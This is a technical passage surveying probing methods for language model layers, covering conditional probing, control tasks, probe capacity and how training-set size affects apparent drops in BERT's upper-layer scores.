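$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}_A} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[a,b](y)\big] \;\ge\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[a,b](y)\big] = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A,B)$$

The probes on the right-hand side include all those on the left, so the minimum on the right can't be higher. Adding a layer therefore can't reduce the accessible information.

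The same proof works if we replace the expectation with an average over the training examples, so adding layers can't raise the probe's lowest possible training loss either. The proof doesn't work for held-out scores, because the probe that fits the training examples best may not be the best on other examples.

Xu and colleagues limit how far an estimate from $N$ examples can be from the true value. With probability at least $1-2\delta$,

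$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the estimate, $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the family fits random noise. This bound is too loose to settle a dispute about one layer. With 100,000 examples, 95% confidence and no probability below 0.7% ($B = 5$), the second term alone allows an error of 0.12 bits. In Hewitt and colleagues' part-of-speech results, neighbouring layers from layer 2 upwards differ by at most 0.016 bits. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case bound.

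### What the upper layers add to the embeddings

If probed alone, a layer that encoded only unusual parts of speech, such as "run" as a noun, would score worse than the embeddings, even though it would supply the information they lack. Conditional probing corrects for this by giving the probe the embeddings along with the layer. Hewitt and colleagues tried it on ELMo and on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer model built like BERT-base. They used linear probes for coarse and fine part-of-speech tags, dependency labels, named entities and sentence sentiment.

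The table shows how much more uncertainty about the label, in bits, remains at RoBERTa's layer 12 than at its best layer. These differences are calculated from the scores that Hewitt and colleagues report for each layer.

| Property | Layer alone | Layer joined to the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| Dependency label | 0.119 | 0.089 |
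| Named entities | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Sentiment | 0.121 | 0.112 |

For part of speech, more than four-fifths of the apparent loss disappears once the probe also has the embeddings. With the 17 tags, layer 4 was the best single layer, but layer 8 was the best one to join to the embeddings. When joined, every layer from 4 to 11 gave 97.7% accuracy, and layer 12 gave 97.5%, compared with 96.9% for layer 12 alone. The upper layers therefore keep nearly all the part-of-speech information that comes from context, and the information that becomes less accessible is mostly already in the embeddings. Kunz and Kuhlmann confirmed on their BERT models that conditional scores generally peak at deeper layers.

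The other three properties show much less of this effect, so the embeddings alone don't make up for everything the top layer lacks. A cumulative probe doesn't have to rely on them alone, because it also has the middle layers.

The part-of-speech result seems to conflict with the idea that the last layers return to the word's identity. Adding the embeddings helped a part-of-speech probe more at layer 12 than at any other layer, but they should add little if layer 12 already identifies the word clearly. Both findings could be true if the final vectors identify the word in a form that suits word prediction but separates nouns from verbs less neatly than the embeddings do. RoBERTa may also behave differently from Voita and colleagues' smaller models.

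In the same scores, extra input rarely made a probe worse. For each of the 12 layers and five properties, we can compare the layer alone with the layer joined to the embeddings, which doubles the width of the input. The uncertainty fell in 56 of the 60 comparisons, stayed the same in two and rose in two, by 0.003 and 0.004 bits. These rises can't be real losses of accessible information, and ordinary variation between training runs could explain them. Hewitt and colleagues also scored the embeddings at both input widths, and those scores differed by up to 0.004 bits although the information was the same.

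Accuracy was less reliable. For sentiment at layer 7, it fell from 87.7% to 86.9% when the embeddings were added, even though the probe's probabilities improved, with uncertainty falling from 0.462 to 0.451 bits. No repeated runs are reported, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

### Distances between labels

If scores fell only because of how researchers train and test probes, the drop should disappear when we measure the vectors directly. *DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) does this by clustering the vectors. It starts with each training example as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the closest clusters with the same label, unless the merged cluster would overlap one with a different label. If the procedure ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate all the training examples.

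Zhou and Srikumar applied this to five tasks: part of speech, dependency relations, semantic relations, and the role and function of prepositions. In the last layer of BERT-base, each task ended with one cluster per label, whereas RoBERTa-large needed 1,487 clusters for 17 part-of-speech tags. But separability doesn't prove that the layer has kept information that holds for new examples, because even random labels can be separable in a space with hundreds of dimensions if there are few enough examples.

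They also measured the smallest gap between clusters with different labels in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The gap grew with depth and then shrank towards the top, and the accuracy of the best classifier they could find rose and fell in a similar way. Small gaps make classification harder. When they grouped pairs of labels by distance in the last layer, the closest group accounted for at least 93% of the best classifier's errors in every task.

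Zhou and Srikumar calculated the gaps with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves as much room as possible between two groups. The method therefore still uses a classifier, but the gap between two fixed clusters is a geometric property that doesn't depend on a random seed or held-out scores, so overfitting can't shrink it. However, the smallest gap depends on a single pair of clusters and on the scale of the vectors. It also describes only one layer at a time, so it supports the view that single layers become harder to use at the top but doesn't show the effect of adding a layer.

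Conventional probes were less stable. For prepositions, the same classifier's accuracy varied by as much as 8% between training runs. The largest shortfall Liu and colleagues found for a mix of BERT's layers, about 3 points, was also on a preposition task.

### Averages with no training

In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of including more layers without training a classifier. They used 12-layer BERT models for six languages and made one vector per word by averaging its vectors from layer 0 up to a chosen layer. In one test, they compared the cosine similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings of how similar the words' meanings are, using 1,888 word pairs in each of four languages.

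Including the lower layers in the average helped, but scores often levelled off or fell when the highest layers were added too, as they did for word similarity in Finnish. The word similarity task involves no training, so a drop there cannot come from classifier overfitting, and adding layers can therefore lower a score for other reasons. Scores also levelled off or fell in some of the study's other tasks, including translating words and predicting how two words are related, but those tasks involve training on labelled pairs, so they don't rule out overfitting.

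In this test, with words encoded outside any sentence, averages over the layers up to the sixth had a mean correlation of 0.561 with the human ratings, compared with 0.218 for averages over the top six layers.

Dilution is the likely cause of the lower scores, because these averages can't reduce the weight of an unhelpful layer. A dominant dimension in an upper layer could add to the problem, as it did in Timkey and van Schijndel's similarity tests. A trained scalar mix should be less affected by dilution.

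### Useful dimensions in the final layers

Durrani and colleagues looked for the most useful dimensions across all of BERT-base's layers. They concatenated the embeddings and 12 layers into 9,984 dimensions and trained a linear probe with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They ranked the dimensions by the size of their weights, then trained new probes on the highest-ranked ones, adding 1% at a time until the accuracy was within half a point of the accuracy with all 9,984.

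They also trained probes on a control task that gives each word a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The control accuracies in the table are the real accuracies minus the reported selectivity (real accuracy minus control accuracy).

| Task | Dimensions selected | Real accuracy: all → selected | Control accuracy: all → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 96.0 → 95.9 | 81.6 → 64.2 |
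| Semantic tags, such as "location" | 400 | 92.1 → 92.1 | 86.3 → 65.0 |
| Phrase chunking | 1,000 | 95.0 → 95.0 | 78.7 → 65.8 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 92.2 → 92.4 | 84.8 → 77.3 |

Removing 96% of the dimensions made the part-of-speech probe much worse at memorising random labels but hardly affected its accuracy on the real task. Most of the dimensions therefore fit one description of distracting features, because they help a probe memorise words without helping it on that task. However, these thousands of surplus inputs did little harm to a linear probe. The largest improvement from removing them was 0.2 points, for CCG supertags.

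The selected dimensions came from every layer of BERT, including the last ones. The middle and higher layers supplied the most for chunking, and the final layers supplied the most for CCG supertags. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layers contain only noise or information that the probe already has. They also suggest that Voita and colleagues' nearest-neighbour test for supertags may have missed information that a trained probe can use.

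The evidence from CCG supertags is weaker than it first appears, because the ranking barely distinguished useful dimensions from others. When Durrani and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 20% of dimensions and zeroed the rest without retraining the probe, it scored 75.1%, compared with 71.1% for a random 20%. For part of speech, the scores were 90.2% and 28.5%, so the ranking was much more informative. Even so, the selected dimensions included some from the final layers. The weights don't show whether the probe needs those dimensions, since lower layers may hold the same information. Testing this would require removing the final layers, retraining the probe and checking whether its held-out score falls.

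## How does the capacity of the probe change the picture?

A larger probe can shrink a drop in score between layers by recovering information that a layer holds in a form too complicated for a smaller probe. It can also enlarge the drop by fitting more of the accidental patterns in its training examples. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used one probe design throughout their BERT study, so we can't tell from their scores which effect was stronger.

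To see how a layer can hide information from a linear probe, suppose a label depends on whether two numbers in a vector, $h_1$ and $h_2$, have the same sign. No linear probe can separate the two labels. A network with four hidden units can, because it can compute

$$|h_1 + h_2| - |h_1 - h_2|$$

which is positive when the signs agree and negative when they differ. If one layer stored the label as a single number and the next stored it in this way, a linear single-layer probe would score lower on the second layer even though no information had gone. A small network could score equally well on both.

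A cumulative probe still has access to the simpler version of the information in the lower layer, so its score can't drop just because the new layer stores that information non-linearly. But more capacity might help the probe separate signals that the scalar mix has blended.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports mixed results from models trained on artificial tasks. Replacing a linear probe with a neural network raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 in one model's second layer but lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another's.

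### The size of the edge probe

Tenney and colleagues designed the edge probe to have limited power of its own, but it still has a lot of adjustable numbers. Its first step projects each token's vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ down to 256 numbers:

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)}\mathbf{e}_i + \mathbf{b}^{(k)}$$

Here $k$ is 1 or 2, since each of the two marked spans has its own projection. To pool a span's tokens, the probe gives each a learned score and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The rest of the probe is the small two-layer network and its output layer.

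The table shows how many trainable parameters the probe has when it is used on BERT-large. Tenney and colleagues don't state the width of the probe's hidden layers, so the count is based on an assumed 256 units in each.

| Part of the probe | Dependencies (two spans, 49 labels) | Part of speech (one span, 48 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar mix of 25 layers | 26 | 26 |
| Projection to 256 numbers | 524,800 | 262,400 |
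| Weighting of tokens in a span | 512 | 256 |
| Two hidden layers | 197,120 | 131,584 |
| Output layer | 12,593 | 12,336 |
| Total | 735,051 | 406,602 |

With 512 units per hidden layer, the dependency probe would have about 1.08 million parameters. A linear probe on one 1,024-number vector would have 50,225 for the same 49 labels.

Layer 24 adds only one of the probe's 735,051 parameters, its mixing weight, so including it barely changes the probe's capacity. If the probe concatenated the layers instead of mixing them, layer 24 would add 524,288 weights to the two projections.

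### Control tasks

A probe with several hundred thousand weights may reach a high score by learning the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by training each kind of probe twice on the same activations, once with real labels and once with random labels.

Their control task for part of speech randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the training and test data counts as an adverb. Each tag occurs about as often as in the real data. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, so the highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in training, plus correct guesses on the rest.

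The second real task was to find each word's syntactic head, for example the verb that a subject belongs to. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

A probe can have low selectivity, meaning a small difference between real and control accuracy, with little overfitting. It can memorise the control task's tag for "dog" and apply it correctly in new sentences, so it can do well on that task with only a small generalisation gap. Hewitt and Liang warn that reducing this gap, the usual aim of regularisation, is not enough to make a probe selective.

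They tested linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers on ELMo's first recurrent layer, training them on 39,832 sentences of news text. For syntactic heads, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores each pair of words as $\mathbf{h}_j^\top A\,\mathbf{h}_i$, where $A$ is a learned matrix. By default, the networks had 1,000 units per hidden layer and no dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The table gives accuracy, with selectivity in brackets.

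| Task | Probe | Default settings | 40% dropout | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| | One hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
| | Two hidden layers | 97.3 (4.2) | 97.4 (3.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |
| Syntactic heads | Bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| | One hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |
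| | Two hidden layers | 93.9 (1.9) | 94.7 (1.3) | 92.8 (3.0) |

For part of speech, accuracy stays between 97.0 and 97.5 in all nine cases, while selectivity ranges from 3.4 to 33.0. Probes with similar accuracy on the real task can therefore differ greatly in how well they memorise words.

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways to limit the probes. Dropout, the most popular method, helped the bilinear probe but did little for the networks. Stopping training early had little effect on part-of-speech tagging. Shrinking the hidden layer worked much better. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer network has about 10,700 parameters instead of 1.07 million, but its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights and training on fewer sentences also helped in some cases.

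For syntactic heads, the networks remained more accurate than the default bilinear probe in most settings. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so a small probe isn't always better.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the part-of-speech mistakes of ten linear probes and ten one-layer networks. The networks were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where "rental" can look like either. But more often than the linear probes, they labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the networks' extra capacity let them combine the plural ending with the proper name, which the linear probes were less able to do. The overall accuracies differed by only 0.1 points.

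The edge probe is large by Hewitt and Liang's standards. They consider even a few hundred hidden units more than necessary, and the edge probe's projection alone has 256 outputs per span. Tenney and colleagues list early stopping and a limit on gradient size among their training settings, but no dropout or weight penalty. Their probe can probably memorise many words, so word identity is a plausible distraction, but this doesn't show that the last layers caused the probe to overfit.

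### ELMo's two layers

Several studies had found that probes were less accurate at part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's second recurrent layer than on its first. Hewitt and Liang probed each layer separately and added a baseline, a recurrent network with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free embeddings. The table again gives accuracy, with selectivity in brackets.

| Task | Probe | Untrained network | First layer | Second layer |
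|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| | One hidden layer | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
| Syntactic heads | Bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| | One hidden layer | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

A linear probe for part of speech is 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is easier to extract from the first layer. The control accuracies fit this idea, since they fall from 71.2 on the first layer to 65.2 on the second. The second layer might therefore represent part of speech just as well as the first and still score lower, because the probe can't use the word's identity as easily.

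A probe's accuracy can be misleading. A linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy is only 0.3 points lower on the untrained network than on ELMo's second layer, even though the untrained network's recurrent weights have learned nothing about language.

A layer can become more selective without becoming better at the real task. The second layer gained 5.4 points of selectivity because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6. Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer's higher selectivity as consistent across all probes, but for syntactic heads the bilinear probe was slightly less selective on that layer.

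The larger probes also shrank the difference in accuracy between the layers. For part of speech, the difference fell from 0.6 points with the linear probe to 0.3 with the network, and for syntactic heads it fell from 5.2 to 3.0. We would expect this if the second layer holds some of its information non-linearly. But part-of-speech scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a difference, and the networks may be better at recovering word identity.

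A drop of a few tenths of a point between two layers is therefore weak evidence of which layer represents the property better. The drop may be no larger than the variation in the experiment. Hewitt and Liang report 89.0 for the bilinear probe on the first layer in one comparison and 89.7 in another, with the same stated settings.

An experimenter could also train each of BERT's cumulative probes on control labels. If the last layers distract the probe by making word identity more prominent, as Voita and colleagues' results suggest, accuracy on the control labels should rise where accuracy on the real labels falls. If both fall, dilution is more likely. The rise might be small because the mix already includes the embeddings, which identify the word.

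### Doubts about control tasks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. Their use rests on the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe, but it also depends on the layer, because the probe has to recover each word from the layer's activations.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after a surprising result. The probe in that study obtains labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. It scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this gap, called selectivity, it would have ranked last among the probes compared, which contradicted the study's other experiments.

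Word identity is only one possible distraction. A control task can test for another by assigning random labels according to that feature. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control gave all states at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, so they had learned more than position. A similar control for BERT's last layers could use sentence position or closeness to a full stop.

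*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels. This is meant to remove the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

### Accuracy against complexity

One argument for larger probes is that the best-scoring probe gives the closest estimate of how much information a layer holds. Another is that most language models have no training goal that rewards linearly separable features, so there is little reason to expect every useful feature to be linear. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) accept both points but argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity works as the only criterion.

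Researchers who care only about accuracy end up building the best possible tagger and learn little about the layer. If simplicity is the only criterion, the best representation is a one-hot encoding, which gives each word a vector of zeros with a one in that word's position. This vector contains no context, but a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Looking up each word's label in a dictionary built from the training data gave 86% accuracy in English.

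Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare probes on both accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve of accuracy against complexity. The area under the curve, called the hypervolume, summarizes how well a representation does over a chosen range of complexity.

For linear probes, one of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the weight matrix $W$. They vary it by adding a penalty to the training loss:

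$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(t^{(i)} \mid \mathbf{h}^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

where $t^{(i)}$ is the correct label of example $i$, $\mathbf{h}^{(i)}$ is its vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For networks, they shuffle the labels of individual training examples and measure how many the probe can still fit. Here "dog" may have a different label each time, so nothing the probe memorises carries over to new sentences. This comes closer to measuring a capacity for overfitting than Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do.

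The experiments used 100 linear probes and 50 networks for each language, task and representation. The networks had zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units, and those with zero were linear probes. For part of speech and dependency labels, probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as those with a lot. With linear probes, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity.

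Pimentel and colleagues say that their linear probes were underfitting because they had few input features and large training sets. They therefore say that any regularisation should lower the probes' test scores. If that also holds for linear probes on BERT's upper layers, overfitting is an unlikely cause of the single-layer drop in part-of-speech scores. The edge probe is larger, so the argument applies to it less directly.

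Capacity mattered more on a harder task, building a full dependency tree by predicting the head of every word. On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, but in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, at 0.27 to BERT's 0.25. Pimentel and colleagues compared the output vectors of different models, not the layers of one model, but one could use the same curves to compare a cumulative probe with and without BERT's last layer.

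### Linear and non-linear probes in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed each layer separately in 25 models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, using data in six languages. The probes used a word's vector to predict either its lemma (the dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") or its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

The linear probe was a ridge regression, which has an exact solution, so its score doesn't depend on random starting weights or a stopping rule. The non-linear probe was a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap as the network's accuracy minus the linear probe's.

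In the first layers, linear probes typically identified 80% to 100% of the lemmas, but this share fell with depth. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT, it fell from about 90% to 30%. The neural network probes' scores fell less, and in English they were 10 to 30 points higher than the linear probes' scores for most models. For inflection, both kinds of probe usually scored between 90% and 100% at every layer and within about 2 points of each other.

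The table gives some of the English results, averaged over all layers.

| Model | Noun lemmas: linear → network | Plural forms: linear → network |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.6% → 77.5% | 98.3% → 98.9% |
| BERT-large | 68.4% → 81.3% | 98.2% → 98.8% |
| GPT-2 Large | 69.1% → 75.4% | 97.5% → 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.2% → 74.7% | 97.2% → 97.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.7% → 76.3% | 98.6% → 99.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 85.6% → 77.4% | 98.9% → 98.2% |

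Li and Subramani conclude that later layers store word identity increasingly non-linearly, while inflection stays linear throughout. BERT's linear probe score for word identity therefore falls partly because the information is stored less linearly, and a neural network probe recovers some of what the linear probe misses. But grammatical categories are closer to inflection than to word identity, and the choice of probe made little difference for inflection.

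The network did worse than the linear probe on Pythia's noun lemmas, perhaps because it has fewer weights. The English data contain 7,848 lemmas. If each is a separate class, a linear probe on BERT-large has about 8 million weights, while the network has about 570,000 because its hidden layer has only 64 units. The two probes also minimise different losses. The gap therefore reflects the network's width and training as well as how the layer stores the information.

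The results for other languages are inconsistent. Li and Subramani write that the linear probe was better at lemmas in all five, but their French accuracy figures mostly favour the network. For French nouns in Goldfish, a small model trained only on French, the linear probe scored 74.9% and the network 89.4%.

They also ran control tasks. Selectivity was between 40 and 60 points for inflection in most languages but near zero for lemmas, which they take as a sign of memorisation. However, predicting a lemma mostly means matching each word to a fixed label, as in the control task. Selectivity for lemmas would probably be low whatever the layer encoded, so it can't show whether the network read the lemma from the layer or memorised it.

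### Comparing scores across probe sizes

To find the cause of a drop, an experimenter could train probes of several sizes on both inputs, for example with projections to 10, 50, 256 and 1,000 numbers. At each size, the drop is the score without the new layer minus the score with it. For single-layer probes, it is the lower layer's score minus the higher layer's. The way the drop changes with probe size should depend on its cause.

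| Cause | Small probes | Large probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the new layer | little or no drop in either score | the held-out score drops, while the training score holds or rises |
| Non-linear storage | both scores drop | the drop shrinks or disappears in both scores |
| Lost information | both scores drop | the held-out drop remains, though the training score may recover through memorisation |

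The last two rows apply mainly to single-layer probes. If both scores of a cumulative probe drop at every probe size, the likely cause is dilution or poorly trained mixing weights. Even for a single layer, a drop at every probe size suggests, but doesn't prove, that the layer lost information, because a different kind of probe might still recover it.

The experimenter should tune dropout and weight penalties separately for each probe size, because a large probe with a strong penalty can behave like a small one.

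Two causes may also act together. If the new layer stores useful information non-linearly and adds noise, the drop in held-out score may shrink at first as the probe grows and then widen again. An experiment with one probe size, such as the 2019 study, would measure the drop at only that size.

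## How does the amount of training data change the picture?

Accidental patterns are weaker in larger samples, so if adding a layer lowers a probe's score because the probe has fitted noise, the drop should shrink as the number of training examples grows. The drop should remain if a layer scores lower because it has lost information, which more examples can't restore.

In principle, an experimenter could separate the two by measuring the drop at several training sizes. With $n$ training examples, a probe's average loss on new examples usually exceeds its lowest possible loss $L^*$ by about $c/n$ once $n$ is large, where $c$ depends on the probe and its input. Changing the input then raises the loss by

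$$D(n) \approx \big(L^*_{\text{new}} - L^*_{\text{old}}\big) + \frac{c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}}{n}$$

If the first difference is 0.02 bits and the second is 500, the loss rises by 0.52 bits with 1,000 examples, 0.07 with 10,000 and 0.025 with 100,000. Nearly all of the rise at 1,000 examples comes from the small sample, while most of the rise at 100,000 would remain however much data were added.

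If a single-layer probe's score still drops at a later layer with plenty of training data, the information may be lost or merely inaccessible to the probe. A cumulative probe can almost entirely ignore a new layer, so with plenty of data, adding the layer should not lower its score. If the score still drops, that points to poor training, such as mixing weights that changed too slowly.

A drop that shrinks as the training set grows is ambiguous too, because the extra examples may help the probe either average out noise or learn a complicated pattern. Larger training sets also tend to mean more training steps, which give the mixing weights more time to change, so the experimenter would have to keep the number of steps fixed.

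### Training-set sizes of the eight tasks

The table gives the sizes that Tenney and colleagues list for the edge-probing tasks. The last column shows the number of parameters per training example for a probe on BERT-large, again assuming 256 units per hidden layer.

| Task | Labels | Training examples | Development examples | Parameters per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 2.1 million | 290,000 | 0.2 |
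| Constituents | 30 | 1.9 million | 255,000 | 0.2 |
| Semantic roles | 66 | 599,000 | 83,000 | 1.2 |
| Coreference | 2 | 248,000 | 43,000 | 2.9 |
| Dependencies | 49 | 204,000 | 25,000 | 3.6 |
| Entities | 18 | 128,000 | 20,000 | 3.1 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 18 | 7,600 | 1,100 | 96 |
| Relations | 19 | 6,900 | 1,100 | 105 |

Overfitting should be by far the worst for proto-roles and relations. Yet these are the two tasks where Tenney and colleagues report that scores keep improving up to BERT's highest layers, while the late drops are probably in tasks with at least 200,000 examples. This is only weak evidence against overfitting as the main cause, because both small tasks depend on meaning, and the upper layers may supply enough useful information to outweigh any overfitting.

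The 2019 bar charts can't show whether scores drop more at the last layers for tasks with less training data, because each task has its own scale. A fair test would vary the training size within one task, for example by training the part-of-speech probes on 7,000 words as well as on 2.1 million.

Tasks with little training data also have small evaluation sets. On the test sets, Tenney and colleagues put the 95% margin of error at about 1 point for proto-roles and at 0.5 or less for the other seven tasks. A margin of 0.5 looks too low for relations, because the usual formula for a proportion gives about 1.4 points with about 2,700 test examples and a score near 82.

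### How many examples does a comparison need?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a way to estimate how much data researchers need to tell two probing set-ups apart. They start with a small pilot study in which the set-ups score $R_1$ and $R_2$. They then look for a training size at which each score is almost certainly within half the gap of the best score its probe could reach, so the ranking shouldn't flip. They use a bound from learning theory:

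$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta\big)}{n}} \le \frac{|R_1 - R_2|}{2}$$

Here $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of different probes the computer can represent, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure, which they set at $10^{-8}$. For a linear probe on BERT-base, they calculate $n \approx 384/(R_1-R_2)^2$. A gap of 3.4 points would need about 325,000 training examples, and a gap of 1 point about 3.8 million.

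However, the calculation seems to undercount the possible probes. Zhu and colleagues multiply the $2^{32}$ values a weight can take by the number of weights. Because each weight can vary independently, they should instead raise $2^{32}$ to the power of the number of weights. This correction would make the recommended sizes more than 350 times larger.

Their simulations are more useful. They drew many test sets and applied McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers using only the examples that only one gets right. They considered a test set large enough if the difference was significant in at least 80% of the simulations. With 16,384 training examples, 4,096 test examples were enough to tell BERT from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, on a past-or-present-tense task, but 1,024 were too few. For that gap of about 3 points, the formula gave a training set roughly 20 times larger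 than the comparison needed.

We can apply the same 80% standard to the 2019 development sets. If two neighbouring cumulative probes disagree in this way on 2% of the examples, the smallest drop that McNemar's test would reliably detect is about 0.07 points for part of speech, 0.25 for dependencies and 1.2 for relations. A half-point drop could therefore go unnoticed in relations, the task where we would expect the most overfitting. These figures ignore variation between training runs.

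Zhu and colleagues also warn that two set-ups with a very small gap, such as half a point, may not truly differ, and if they don't, more data won't create a difference. They recommend repeating the pilot study on different samples. When they compared a linear probe with a small network on detecting swapped words, the average gap was 1.3 points, but even 16,384 test examples were not enough to tell the probes apart reliably.

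### Do drops between layers shrink with more data?

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) varied the amount of probe training data. They trained recurrent encoders on several tasks, froze them and probed each layer separately with a network of 1,000 hidden units. The probes predicted parts of speech or CCG supertags and were trained on 1%, 10% or all of about 40,000 sentences.

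The main comparison was with untrained encoders, which kept their random starting weights. With all of the probe's training data, the best layer of an untrained encoder reached about 93.8% on part-of-speech tagging, only 3 points below the best trained encoder, a bidirectional language model. With 1% of the data, the untrained encoder fell to 79.5% and the language model only to 94.8%. Giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data scored 81.8%.

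Zhang and Bowman suspected that with enough examples the probe could identify the neighbouring words from an untrained encoder's vectors and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. In a further test, probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained encoders than from any trained one.

In the study's tables, the untrained encoder's first layer scored 4.6 to 5.0 points below its embeddings with 1% of the data, but 3.5 to 3.7 points above them with all the data. The vectors were the same in both cases, so the drop at 1% was due to the sample size and can't mean that the first layer lacked the information.

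The next table shows how many points of part-of-speech accuracy the probe lost when it used the second recurrent layer instead of the first. A negative number means accuracy was higher with the second layer. The translation encoder was trained on 5 million sentence pairs and the other trained encoders on 63 million sentences. "Attention" means that the decoder had access to the encoder's vector for every word during pretraining.

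| Encoder | All probe data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Two-way language model | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Translation, no attention | 2.9 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Skip-thought (predicts the neighbouring sentences), with attention | 4.9 | 9.0 | 20.4 |
| Autoencoder (reproduces its input), no attention | 21.5 | 22.3 | 20.0 |

Most of these drops shrank as the probe received more data. For the skip-thought encoder, the drop shrank from 20.4 points to 4.9. Part of this is a ceiling effect, since scores near 100% leave little room for a gap. But the second layer's error rate also went from about three times the first layer's to about twice, so the ceiling doesn't explain all of the shrinkage.

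The autoencoder's drop stayed at 20 points or more, as we would expect if the second layer had lost information. With all the data, the probe on that layer scored 70.2%, far below the 89.9% from giving each word its most frequent tag, so the probe often couldn't identify the word. The decoder has no attention and receives only the encoder's final state, so training doesn't directly reward the second layer for keeping each word identifiable at its own position.

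These are single-layer probes on recurrent networks, so they don't test the drop that Tenney and colleagues saw in BERT. But they show that a drop measured at only one training size can mislead. With a probe trained on 1% of the data, the skip-thought encoder's second layer would look nearly as poor as the autoencoder's.

### Loss-data curves

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) recommends plotting a loss-data curve, which shows a probe's held-out loss against the number of training examples. If the curves for two representations cross, the better choice depends on the size of the dataset.

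Their theoretical example uses strings of $d$ bits. The label is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, and the probe has to learn which positions count. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that equals the label most of the time, say 90%. The single bit gives 90% accuracy almost at once but never more. The raw string is of little use until the probe has seen about $d$ suitable examples. A learner that treats those examples as linear equations modulo 2 and solves them then gets every label right. The raw string therefore scores lower in small samples, even though it holds more information and contains no noise. The result also depends on the learner, since a linear probe would fail on the raw string at any sample size.

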